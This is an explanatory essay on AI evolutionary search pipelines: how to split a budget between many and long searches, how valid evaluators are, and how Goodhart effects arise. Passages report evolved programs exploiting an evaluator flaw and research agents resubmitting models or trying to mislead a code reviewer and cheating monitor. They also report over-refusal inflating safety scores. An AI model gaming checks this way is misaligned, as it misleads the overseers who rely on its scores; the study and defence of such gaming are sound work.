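In *Evolution or Illusion?* (IBM Research, September 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues measured how much this division matters. They ran three search methods, all using the same language model, on five tasks. For each pairing of method and task, they ran 40 independent searches of 200 rounds, for a total of 8,000 candidates. OpenEvolve divides its candidates into islands, EvoX also revises its selection rule as it goes, and AdaEvolve adapts its search during the run. Two tasks were mathematical, and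 the other three involved serving language models, broadcasting data cheaply and scheduling database transactions.

The researchers did not need a new experiment for each combination of width and depth. To find out what 10 searches of 50 rounds would have achieved, they cut all 40 logged searches off after round 50 and calculated the average best score over every possible group of 10. If the 40 scores in ascending order are x(1) to x(40), the expected best of *w* searches is

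```
sum over i of  x(i) × C(i − 1, w − 1) / C(40, w)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that search number i is the best in a randomly chosen group. Unlike k(N), this formula assumes no bell curve, but it can't predict results for more searches than the log contains.

With about 800 candidates to spend, the best divisions for the three computing tasks were as follows, with the number of searches first and the number of rounds second:

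| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving language models | 4 × 196 | 36 × 22 | 7 × 115 |
| Broadcasting data | 6 × 134 | 5 × 162 | 7 × 114 |
| Scheduling transactions | 4 × 198 | 13 × 60 | 19 × 40 |

No single rule fits all nine cases, but the exact optimum sometimes matters little. On the serving task, for example, 40 full-length EvoX searches scored 26.256, while a single search averaged 26.254.

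On other tasks, the best method depended on the number of searches. On the broadcasting task, EvoX came last with one search and first with 40. Its expected score rose from 1.19 to 1.82 (in thousandths), while AdaEvolve's rose only from 1.50 to 1.59. In the formula's terms, EvoX had a lower mean and a larger spread. Someone who compared the methods on one search each would have chosen AdaEvolve and got a worse result from 40 searches than with EvoX.

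The ranking at 40 searches is not certain either. When the group includes all 40, the expected best is the highest score observed, and Oved and colleagues acknowledge that a few lucky searches determined it. Another 40 searches might produce a different ranking. Their method also works only after the searches have been run, and they do not know how to predict the best division without first exploring many combinations.

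### A scheduler that did one transaction in a hundred

The most striking gain from extra width in the study was false. The transaction task asks for a program that orders database transactions so that they all finish quickly. The score is 1,000,000 divided by one plus the total time taken for three sets of 100 transactions. EvoX's best program took 227 units of time and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best took 46 and scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result.

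It did so by scheduling one transaction from each set and skipping the other 99. The evaluator checked that the returned list had no repeats or invalid entries, but not that it included every transaction. OpenEvolve's best program used the same gap less conspicuously, dropping about 45 transactions from one set and completing the other two. Of the three winning programs, only EvoX's scheduled every transaction.

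Two of AdaEvolve's 40 searches found the extreme version. Three searches chosen at random from the 40 would have included at least one of them about 15 per cent of the time, and ten would have done so 44 per cent of the time. If one search has a 5 per cent chance of finding a flaw in the evaluator, 40 independent searches have an 87 per cent chance of finding one. A wider run therefore also searches more thoroughly for flaws. Oved and colleagues see this as an argument for wide runs, since they expose weaknesses that a small test would miss. But wide runs expose these weaknesses only if someone examines the winning program; otherwise, they are just more likely to return a useless program with an excellent score.

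The false result also makes AdaEvolve's best depth on this task, 40 rounds, weak evidence that longer searches are wasteful. The score that stopped improving came from the program that skipped its work, so we can infer little from it about how long to run a search in which programs do the work.

### Counting tokens instead of candidates

Comparing methods by their number of candidates is fair only if each candidate takes the same amount of computation. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), the same team, Oved, Pony and colleagues, went back to the 600 logged searches and counted every token the models read or wrote. One candidate used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens. On one task, one method used 1.9 times as much computation as another for the same number of candidates.

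The largest difference was with independent sampling, in which a model writes each program from the task description alone. Researchers often use this as a baseline to show that evolution helps. A fresh sample used only 4,000 to 6,000 tokens, because its prompt did not include the program to improve or examples from the archive. A user could generate about six samples with the tokens needed for one evolved candidate.

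Once both sides had the same number of tokens and the researchers had removed programs that exploited the evaluators, evolution beat sampling by 5 per cent or less in 11 of the 15 pairings of task and method, and sampling was slightly ahead in one. Evolution won by 23 to 28 per cent in the other three, which were all on the Heilbronn problem of placing points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think this is because a good arrangement of points can keep improving through many small edits. On the transaction task, removing the exploits mattered even more than matching token counts, and the ratio of AdaEvolve's score to the sampling score fell from 5.06 to 1.02.

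Despite these results, evolution may still be worth the money in some cases. The comparison covered only about a fifth of the logged evolutionary search because the pool of independent samples ran out. At that point, evolution was still improving, while sampling had almost stopped improving. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results on the two mathematical tasks, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by an average of 30 per cent on the three computing tasks, and by 53 to 59 per cent on broadcasting. Percentage differences in score can also understate a gain, since a 1 per cent improvement may be enough to break a mathematical record rather than match it. Still, anyone who approves a large evolutionary run can reasonably ask how independent sampling did with the same number of tokens.

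### What happens during a long search

Logs can also show what kinds of edits a search made. EvoTrace, the collection of 121 logged runs by Pelleriti and colleagues, covers 16 tasks and five language models. The researchers had a language model sort each edit into one or more of nine types. The most common type was changing numerical settings, such as how fast a search narrows. Edits that added or removed an outside software library were rare, but their odds of improving the score were 3.58 times those of other edits. That ratio was 1.61 for edits that made the code more efficient and 1.55 for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm.

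The first of these figures is the least certain, because it comes from only 104 edits and the model's labels for that type agreed poorly with a human's. Tuning had some use, since it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general. But a search may be an inefficient way to tune numbers. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical tasks and let a standard optimiser adjust their settings, using only 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the result equalled or beat the run's final best score. For one program, the optimiser reached 0.886, while 100 rounds of evolution had reached 0.521.

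Long searches also repeated themselves. In a typical run, about 30 per cent of the lines of code added by edits had already appeared in an ancestor program and been deleted. They often returned only about five rounds after deletion, and their share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one program, edits changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back twice. Some of this repetition is sensible, since restoring a line can undo a mistake. The main text describes the lines as exact copies, but an appendix indicates that the total also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing, so the share of truly restored code may be lower.

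Even the breakthroughs depended heavily on chance. The researchers gave a model the exact prompts that had produced 36 new best programs, running each prompt ten times. The typical replay produced a working program that differed from the original and reached 76 per cent of its score. A search may therefore miss a breakthrough because the model happened to write a worse program from a prompt that contained the right idea. This is a reason to try a promising prompt several times before moving on.

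More rounds also give a search more chances to fit the visible test. Of the 30 contest series that Pelleriti and colleagues rescored, 9 improved on both the public and the hidden tests, 9 improved on the public tests but got worse on the hidden ones, and 12 did not change on the hidden tests. The choice of problem predicted this overfitting better than the choice of pipeline. On one contest problem, three of the four systems lost points, so a pipeline's good record on other tasks is only weak evidence that it will do well on a new one.

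### Choosing the settings

A small pilot can supply the numbers for the formula. Suppose ten pilot searches average 50 points with a standard deviation of 4. Going from 10 searches to 40 raises k from 1.54 to 2.16, which raises the expected best score by about 2.5 points. If a second generator averages only 48 but has a standard deviation of 8, its best score from 40 searches should be about 65, compared with 59 for the first. These estimates are rough, because a standard deviation estimated from ten searches is uncertain by about a quarter, and some of the measured spread will be evaluator error rather than real differences between candidates.

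The same pilot can help decide how many rounds to run in each search. If scores have stopped rising by round 60, the remaining rounds would probably be more useful in new searches. If recent edits mostly change numbers, an ordinary optimiser can tune them with less compute. A search should get more rounds if it is still making structural improvements, as on the Heilbronn problem. Before relying on a plateau in scores, someone should check that the highest-scoring program does the whole task.

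Variety is harder to set because there is no single control for it. Operators can use several language models, begin from different programs or give agents different starting points, as Wen and colleagues did by assigning their agents research directions. The form of the request also affects variety. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that changes to numbers made up 20 per cent of a model's changed lines when it proposed edits, but only 2 per cent when it rewrote the whole program. With any method, operators need to check that the scores vary more, since candidates can look different and still perform alike. The citation studies suggest changing one element of a good solution in an unusual way before trying candidates that are unusual in every respect, though that evidence comes from published papers.

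A wide run gives the overseer many separate winners to check and a higher chance that one of them exploits a flaw, but it also provides a comparison that a single search can't. AdaEvolve's result of 21,277 was suspicious partly because 38 other searches with the same method had found nothing like it.

In a deep run, a flaw can spread because each new candidate builds on earlier ones. In the worst transaction search that Oved and colleagues examined, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, so checking the runners-up would not have found a program without it. The remedy is to check during the search, which doesn't require re-running every program. The researchers followed each search in order and re-ran a program only when it would have beaten the best one that had already passed their check. That took about six re-runs per search instead of 200, or roughly 240 for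 40 searches.

Variety takes the most judgment to oversee. Increasing it makes the worst candidates worse by as much as it makes the best ones better. Bad candidates are harmless when they are arrangements of points, but may not be when they are molecules. Reviewers also have to understand more kinds of solution, and the most productive edits can be among the hardest to review. For example, a program that imports an outside library may bring in thousands of lines of code that the pipeline did not write and the reviewer has never seen. Allowing only approved libraries avoids this but may exclude some of the best candidates.

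## Designing the score that decides which ideas survive

Extra candidates help only to the extent that the score tracks the quality people want. An evaluator's *predictive validity* is the strength of that link, often expressed as the correlation *r* between score and true quality across candidates. An *r* of 0 means the score is no guide to quality, and an *r* of 1 means it ranks candidates perfectly. Improving *r* costs money that could otherwise pay for more candidates, so a designer needs a way to compare the benefits of each.

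### Better tests or more candidates

Suppose that score and quality are jointly normal, which means that both follow bell curves and that average quality rises in a straight line with the score. If we measure both in standard deviations from their means, a candidate with score *s* has an expected quality of r × s. The top score among N candidates averages k(N), the expected maximum used earlier to compare numbers of candidates, so

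```
expected quality of the top scorer = r × k(N)
```

| r | 100 candidates | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.62 | 1.93 | 2.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 2.31 | 2.92 |
| 0.8 | 2.01 | 2.59 | 3.08 | 3.89 |

With r = 0.8, the top-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected quality of 2.01, compared with 1.93 for the top-scoring of 10,000 candidates with r = 0.5. At 1,000 candidates, raising r from 0.5 to 0.6 improves expected quality about as much as generating ten times as many candidates. A poor test also reduces the benefit of a larger run. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds 1.08 when r is 0.8, but only 0.40 when r is 0.3.

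Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, made this argument about drug development. After inflation, the cost of each new drug rose almost a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, although chemists had learned to make and test molecules far faster. In their model, every molecule has a test result and a true clinical value, which are jointly normal with correlation r. A company pursues the molecules whose test results exceed one threshold, and a molecule counts as good if its clinical value exceeds a second threshold. Screening more molecules lets the company set a stricter test threshold. If it screens 1,000 for each one it pursues, it can set the threshold at the top 0.1 per cent.

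Scannell and Bosley then calculated what share of the pursued molecules would be good if one molecule in 100 were good, and if one in 100,000 were. Over much of the range they examined, changing r by 0.1 altered that share more than screening ten times as many molecules did. When r was very low, extra screening hardly helped.

They also compared one good filter with a series of weaker ones, when a tenth of the molecules are good and each filter accepts the top tenth on its own test. One filter with r = 0.9 found a good molecule for every 14 screened. Two filters with r = 0.7 needed 33, and three with r = 0.6 needed 70. The single filter also accepted the smallest share of bad molecules.

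Adding a second test can make selection worse if it agrees closely with the first test but poorly with quality. Suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with quality, while the second has a correlation of 0.8 with the first test and only 0.2 with quality. If two candidates score the same on the first test, the one that scores higher on the second is worse on average, because the second test mostly shares the first test's errors. Agreement between two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that either one measures quality.

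### Objections and evidence for quantity

The historical evidence for the argument is suggestive at best. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, point out that testing a few hundred compounds in living animals around 1930 was more productive for antibacterial drugs than screening about ten million compounds against isolated targets around 2000. But the chemists of 1930 may also have done better because the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Scannell and Bosley call such explanations vague. They suggest instead that good tests fall out of use once they have found good drugs, while poor tests stay in use because the disease remains uncured. That is also a hypothesis, although *The predictive validity crisis* (Scannell and Singh, 2025) still treats falling validity as the core problem.

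In practice, r is hard to measure. Molecules that fail early tests never reach patients, so nobody learns how they would have done, and Scannell and colleagues say it takes a sample in the hundreds to tell an r of 0.5 from one of 0.7. Someone running a pipeline can often measure r more easily by putting a random sample of candidates, including low scorers, through a slower and more trustworthy test. With 100 such candidates, an estimate of 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.15.

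Scannell and Bosley also repeated their analysis without the bell curves and got mostly similar results, but sometimes different ones. Searching more candidates can also yield better ones. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* searched libraries of 7 million and 2.6 billion molecules using docking, in which a program estimates how well a molecule fits a protein. The larger library produced more potent molecules, though the team tested only 34 from the smaller one. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* cites other side-by-side comparisons in which larger libraries also did better. In *DrugGym*, a simulation of drug discovery programmes, scoring 20 molecules for each one tested raised the success rate from 0.07 to 0.73.

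These results fit the formula, since the scoring method stayed the same while the number of candidates grew. They also suggest a way to combine many candidates with accurate scoring. Suppose a cheap test with r = 0.5 picks the top 100 of 10,000 candidates, and an expensive, perfectly accurate test then picks the best of those. The winner's expected quality is about 3.5, compared with 1.93 for the cheap test alone and 2.51 for the expensive test on 100 random candidates.

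### When the highest scores are the largest errors

All these calculations assume that average quality keeps rising with the score, even among the highest scores. This assumption fails when scoring errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than they would be under a bell curve.

Suppose the score equals true quality for almost every candidate, but one candidate in a thousand hits a flaw that adds 10 standard deviations to its score. The correlation between score and quality is still 0.95. The top scorer of 100 candidates has an expected quality of 2.27, but this falls to 1.37 with 1,000 candidates, because the winner has probably hit the flaw. With 10,000 it is still only 1.50. These figures hold only if candidates that hit the flaw are otherwise as good as the rest, and the scheduler that skipped 99 of every 100 transactions was not.

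*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about selecting candidates that score above a threshold. It treats the score as true value plus an independent error. If the error's tail is as light as a bell curve's and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the selected candidates rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, their expected true value instead falls back to the average for all candidates, so selection does no better than choosing at random.

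Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and found that dependence does not change the kind of outcome when the error and the true value both have light tails. With a heavy-tailed error, they constructed a case where raising the score makes the true result worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) likewise finds that as the error's tail gets heavier, strong selection becomes first useless and then harmful.

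How often this happens in practice is less clear. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two models that rate chatbot answers looked mostly light-tailed. In docking, however, *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* reports that larger libraries are more likely to contain molecules that score well because of weaknesses in the scoring. One precaution is to cap the score, which doesn't eliminate errors but limits their size, so that a single huge one can't outweigh everything else.

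### A score built from several benchmarks

A study that Anthropic released in August 2026 shows how these considerations work in a real evaluator. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train bad habits out of small language models. They studied ten such failures:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
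- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each candidate was a training method, written as a program that trained a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents shared their results and could build on each other's code.

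Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. Before including a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right, that the test provoked the intended behaviour, and that it differed from the others in the set. The jailbreak benchmarks, for example, disguised harmful requests by adding a string of adversarial text, framing them as a role-play, or rewording them.

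For each benchmark, the evaluator calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

```
closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)
```

The fraction of the gap closed on each benchmark is 0 if the model did not improve, 1 if it reached a perfect score, and negative if it got worse. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is the nth root of the product of n values. Closing 90, 90 and 10 per cent of the gap on three benchmarks gives an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a geometric mean of 43 per cent. Closing 60 per cent on all three gives 60 per cent either way, so the geometric mean favours the balanced method. If the model fails to improve on even one benchmark, the overall score is zero.

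A side experiment on sycophancy shows how strict this scoring is. When the researchers allowed only standard fine-tuning, the best method closed 37 per cent of the gap on one benchmark but 1.1 per cent on another, and its overall score was 4.5 per cent. Using the closed fraction also caps each benchmark's contribution at 1, however odd the result.

The formula also has drawbacks. When the baseline is high, small changes count for a lot. Two extra correct answers in 100 close 4 per cent of the gap from a baseline of 0.5, but 20 per cent from a baseline of 0.9, the highest the researchers allowed. And with ten or more measures, one that has little room to improve can ruin an otherwise good score. For runs that tackled ten problems at once, the researchers therefore took the geometric mean of only the measures that had improved and multiplied it by the share that had improved. Closing 40 per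 cent of the gap on each of five measures out of ten then scores 20 per cent.

### Safeguards around the score

The researchers added four safeguards so that a high score would be more likely to reflect a real change in behaviour.

| Safeguard | How it works | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Capability check | Rejects a method if the model gets clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions | Moderate losses, and losses of other abilities |
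| Isolated held-out benchmark | Tests the same failure in a new setting, with data in an account that the agents cannot read | Forms of the failure that arise in a different way |
| Frozen description | The agent explains its method before training and cannot change the explanation once results arrive | An honestly described method that suits only the benchmarks |
| Code review | Claude Opus 4.8 checks the code for benchmark data or help from stronger models, and checks that it matches the description | Anything the reviewing model overlooks |

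The capability check was loose. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95 per cent confidence interval on one of the tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a score had to drop by more than about 11 to 13 points for the method to be rejected. Every selected method passed, although the instruction-following score fell for all ten alignment failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. The method for reward hacking also lowered its model's arithmetic score by 10 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, says in its results that the methods preserve general capability, while the later version says "largely preserves".

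Detecting a drop half as large would take about four times as many questions. An easier improvement would be to compare the two models question by question, since both answer the same ones.

The runs on ten problems at once show how much a limit can matter. In these runs, 12 agents spent a week making a 32-billion-parameter model behave better in simulated conversations. Because a model that refuses everything looks very safe, the researchers rejected any version that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original. The highest-scoring version reached 48.02 but failed this check, and the best version that passed scored 21.61. Of the 73 versions that failed some check, 69 failed this one. The winning version only just passed. We should expect this when refusing more also raises the score, because the search will tend to push refusals close to the limit.

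### Results and the comparison with researchers

According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The researchers also ran Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and a judge model rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The selected methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

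The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri and on larger models. The benchmark was part of the selection for those methods, so Petri was the real held-out test.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The agents had been optimising for that same audit, so this is weaker evidence than the main results.

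Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

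The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea passed the capability check with a score above zero, but one benchmark without improvement is enough for a zero, and the researchers could not find and fix the problem. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

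Anthropic's headline figures for deception need similar care. The agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent, but the agents' figure averages the final results of whole searches, while the researchers' averages six single ideas. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human idea at 20 per cent. That idea and the agents' winning method in one run shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it.

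Human ideas did not help as starting points either. Thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the system chose its own direction. In these experiments, people contributed more by choosing and checking the benchmarks than by suggesting methods.

### One benchmark against several

To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise for a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. Of two benchmarks the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0 per cent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9 per cent.

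They repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each optimising a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods, of which they trained and scored 453.

| Benchmark the team optimised | Gap closed on it by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

When the researchers tested each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not optimised, every team's average score changed by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scoring on a single benchmark also rewarded refusal. On HarmBench, methods that failed the check for refusing too many harmless requests closed 80.1 per cent of the gap, while those that passed closed 28.6 per cent. On StrongREJECT, the figures were 95.2 and 43.1 per cent. One rejected model answered only 6 per cent of harmless requests, far below the required minimum of 58 per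 cent.

This is strong evidence against relying on one benchmark, at least for these two failures. It doesn't show how many benchmarks are enough, because the researchers did not compare, say, two with five.

Even a combined score can stop being useful near the top of the ranking. The researchers ran Petri on four methods of different ranks to test for deception and prompt injection. Lower ratings indicate safer behavior.

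| Method audited | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| At the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The score separated poor methods from decent ones, but almost all the improvement came in the lower half of the ranking. One possible reason is that the benchmarks gave no more useful information beyond that point. Another is that such small models could not get much safer in 30 minutes of training. Four methods per failure are too few to tell which explanation is right, or even whether the improvement stopped. But a pipeline reports its top-scoring candidate, so an overseer needs to know how well the score predicts quality among the top candidates as well as across all of them.

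### Cheating and what the score left out

After the runs, a monitoring model read the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 per cent) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In other cases, agents tried to mislead the code reviewer or used training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the 39 became a reported method, though one lucky resubmission ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted.

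The true rate may be higher, since the monitor could count only the cases it detected. Chen and colleagues say their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself. Resubmission, at least, is easy to fix, because an agent gains nothing from another attempt if the evaluator returns the stored score for an identical model.

The capability tests did not cover abilities such as programming. In the main runs, each score measured one failure, so a method could make another failure worse without losing points. Behaviour that has no benchmark, or that appears only once in many thousands of conversations, could not affect the score. Problems that emerge only over days of independent work could not affect it either, because each method had 30 minutes of training and a short evaluation. The researchers also did not check whether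 the improvements would last through further training on other tasks.

Many of the checks also relied on related models. Claude models proposed the methods, reviewed the code, looked for cheating, and conducted and judged the Petri audits. If these models share a blind spot, several layers of checking could miss the same problem. Scannell and Bosley warned about this situation, in which tests correlate more with each other than with the goal.

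### Choices for the designer

A designer deciding between a better test and a larger run can start by measuring r on a random sample of candidates. If r is low, improving the test will usually help more. If a good test already exists but is slow, a quick first filter can give it a much better set of candidates. The first filter should be lenient, since any good candidate it rejects never reaches the later test.

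Several benchmarks are safer than one if they differ in ways that matter, but they take more computing time. Scoring ten failures with three to five benchmarks each would have required 30 to 50 evaluations per method, so the larger runs used a single Petri audit instead. This made the search faster, but the audit could no longer serve as an independent check, as it had in the main study.

How to combine benchmarks depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A geometric mean suits a safety property that has to hold in every setting. An ordinary average is better when the benchmarks are substitutes for one another, or when one is so noisy that its score would often be zero by chance.

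A candidate's side effects can either lower its score or, past a set limit, disqualify it. If they only lower the score, a large gain can outweigh a serious loss. A limit prevents this, but a pass doesn't show how close the candidate came to the limit unless the size of each loss is reported with it.

Some designers will also want to require novelty. In two runs, Chen and colleagues trained a method only if a judge model rated it surprising enough. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better, but on the Petri audit the winning method was much safer on power seeking and less safe on sycophancy. Requiring novelty may help a search that is stuck on similar ideas, but it does not replace a measure of quality.

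Designers also choose how much to tell the generator. Chen and colleagues named the benchmarks and explained what each measured, but kept the questions secret. This information helped the agents aim at the right behaviour, as human researchers would, but also let some of them imitate a benchmark's format. The agents knew that a held-out benchmark existed, but not which one.

Finally, the designer has to decide which tests to hold back. Holding back a test makes the score narrower, and the single-benchmark experiments show how much harm that can do. But a test that guides the search can no longer provide independent evidence about the winner. A designer with only two good benchmarks must either score ideas on just one or have no independent test, so building a third may help more than running the search longer.

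## Using judges when ideas cannot be tested directly

A program can score a cap set by counting its points, but it has no similar way to score a proposed experiment. When a real test would take months, pipeline designers often use a judge instead, either a language model or a person, who reads the candidates and picks the best. The judge's opinion becomes the score, so the score's predictive validity depends on how well a reader can foresee results. Several experiments have measured this.

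### A tournament between hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, built on the company's Gemini models, is a well-known pipeline of this kind. A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language and gets back a ranked list of hypotheses with suggested experiments. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the ranking stage an "idea tournament". A run works as follows:

1. Several agents search the literature and write hypotheses. Some hypotheses come from a simulated debate, in which the model plays experts who criticise and refine a proposal.
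2. A reviewing agent discards hypotheses that are plainly flawed or already known.
3. The rest enter the tournament with a rating of 1,200 each. A ranking agent compares two at a time and picks a winner, after a debate of several turns for the leading hypotheses and a single comparison for the others.
4. The pipeline raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's.
5. Other agents combine, simplify or extend the top hypotheses. The new versions join as extra competitors and do not replace their parents, so a bad revision cannot push out a good original.

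The cycle then repeats, and the agents also receive a summary of the criticisms that came up most often.

The ratings use the Elo system, which comes from chess:

```
expected result for A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))
new rating of A       = old rating of A + K × (result − expected result)
```

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose K is 32, a common value in chess, and a new hypothesis rated 1,200 meets one rated 1,300. The new hypothesis has an expected result of 0.36. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or 20.5 points, and the ratings become 1,220.5 and 1,279.5. If it loses, it drops only 11.5 points and the other hypothesis gains the same amount. The system saves a lot of work because it doesn't need to compare every pair, which would take 4,950 matches for 100 hypotheses.

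An Elo rating measures a hypothesis only relative to its competitors, so one hypothesis will finish first even if all of them are wrong. A lead of 100 points means that the judge is expected to prefer the leader about 64 per cent of the time. It does not measure the chance that the hypothesis will work in a laboratory.

### What the laboratory confirmed

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested some of the co-scientist's suggestions about liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. They asked it how chemical changes that switch genes on and off might contribute to the disease. It proposed three types of protein as drug targets, and one of the human authors chose two more from the literature. The team then tested drugs against all five on organoids, tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown in a laboratory.

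Drugs against two of the co-scientist's three targets reduced scarring at doses that did not harm the cells. One of these drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators have approved for cancer. The drug against the third target did not reduce scarring and was toxic. Neither of the scientist's two choices worked.

The result is encouraging for the two drugs, but it is weak evidence about the judge. If two of the five targets work, splitting the five at random into groups of three and two would put both successes in the group of three 30 per cent of the time. The comparison was also with one scientist's choices, not with hypotheses that the tournament had ranked low, so it can't show whether a high rating predicts success. Organoids are also a stand-in for patients, and Guan and colleagues note that many fibrosis drugs looked promising in preclinical studies and then failed in clinical trials.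 The co-scientist's developers intend it to work with researchers, and Nature Asia reports their view that a scientist would always be involved.

### Rating ideas before anyone tries them

A larger experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), had the same reviewers judge AI and expert ideas. 49 natural language processing researchers each wrote one idea for a new way of prompting language models, and an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics, using the same template. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style. In a small trial, expert judges could only guess which of the rewritten proposals came from the AI. In the main study, 79 experts reviewed the proposals without knowing their source.

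The reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility and slightly higher overall, but those differences could easily be chance. The human ideas may not have been the researchers' best, since 37 of the 49 researchers thought of theirs on the spot, and on average the group ranked their submissions only in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas. The AI proposals were also about 30 per cent longer, which may have raised their scores if reviewers favour detail.

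The agent wrote 4,000 short ideas per topic. Its prompt listed the titles of earlier ideas so that it would not repeat them, but only about 200 ideas were left after the researchers removed near-duplicates, and each batch contained fewer new ideas than the one before. If idea quality is normally distributed, the best of 4,000 independent ideas should be about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, but the best of 200 only about 2.75.

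Claude 3.5 Sonnet also chose the best of these ideas, in a five-round tournament. The researchers had first tested it on pairs of submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading AI conference. Each pair had one accepted and one rejected paper, both rewritten as proposals, and it picked the accepted one 71.4 per cent of the time. It did much worse on the study's own ideas. The researchers took the quarter that reviewers had rated highest and the quarter they had rated lowest, and checked how often a judge could tell which group an idea belonged to. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The Claude judge was right 53.3 per cent of the time, and half of the human reviewers predicted the other half's ratings with 56.1 per cent accuracy. On the same measure, human reviewers of finished papers had reached 66 per cent at one conference and 71.9 per cent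 at another.

The test covered at most 74 ideas, so gaps of a few points mean little. But a judge that did well on conference papers was barely better than guessing on new ideas, which is a reason to test a judge on the kind of candidate it will be used to judge. When the first author re-ranked the agent's ideas by hand, only 17 of the 49 choices matched the model's, and reviewers gave the hand-picked set a higher overall score, 5.34 against 4.85. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these numbers are not an estimate of how well today's judges would do.

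### What happened when people carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), by the same team, tested whether the ratings predicted how the ideas would fare in practice. Each of 43 researchers received one idea at random from topics they had chosen, and spent an average of 103 hours carrying it out and writing a short paper. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the AI. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

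| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
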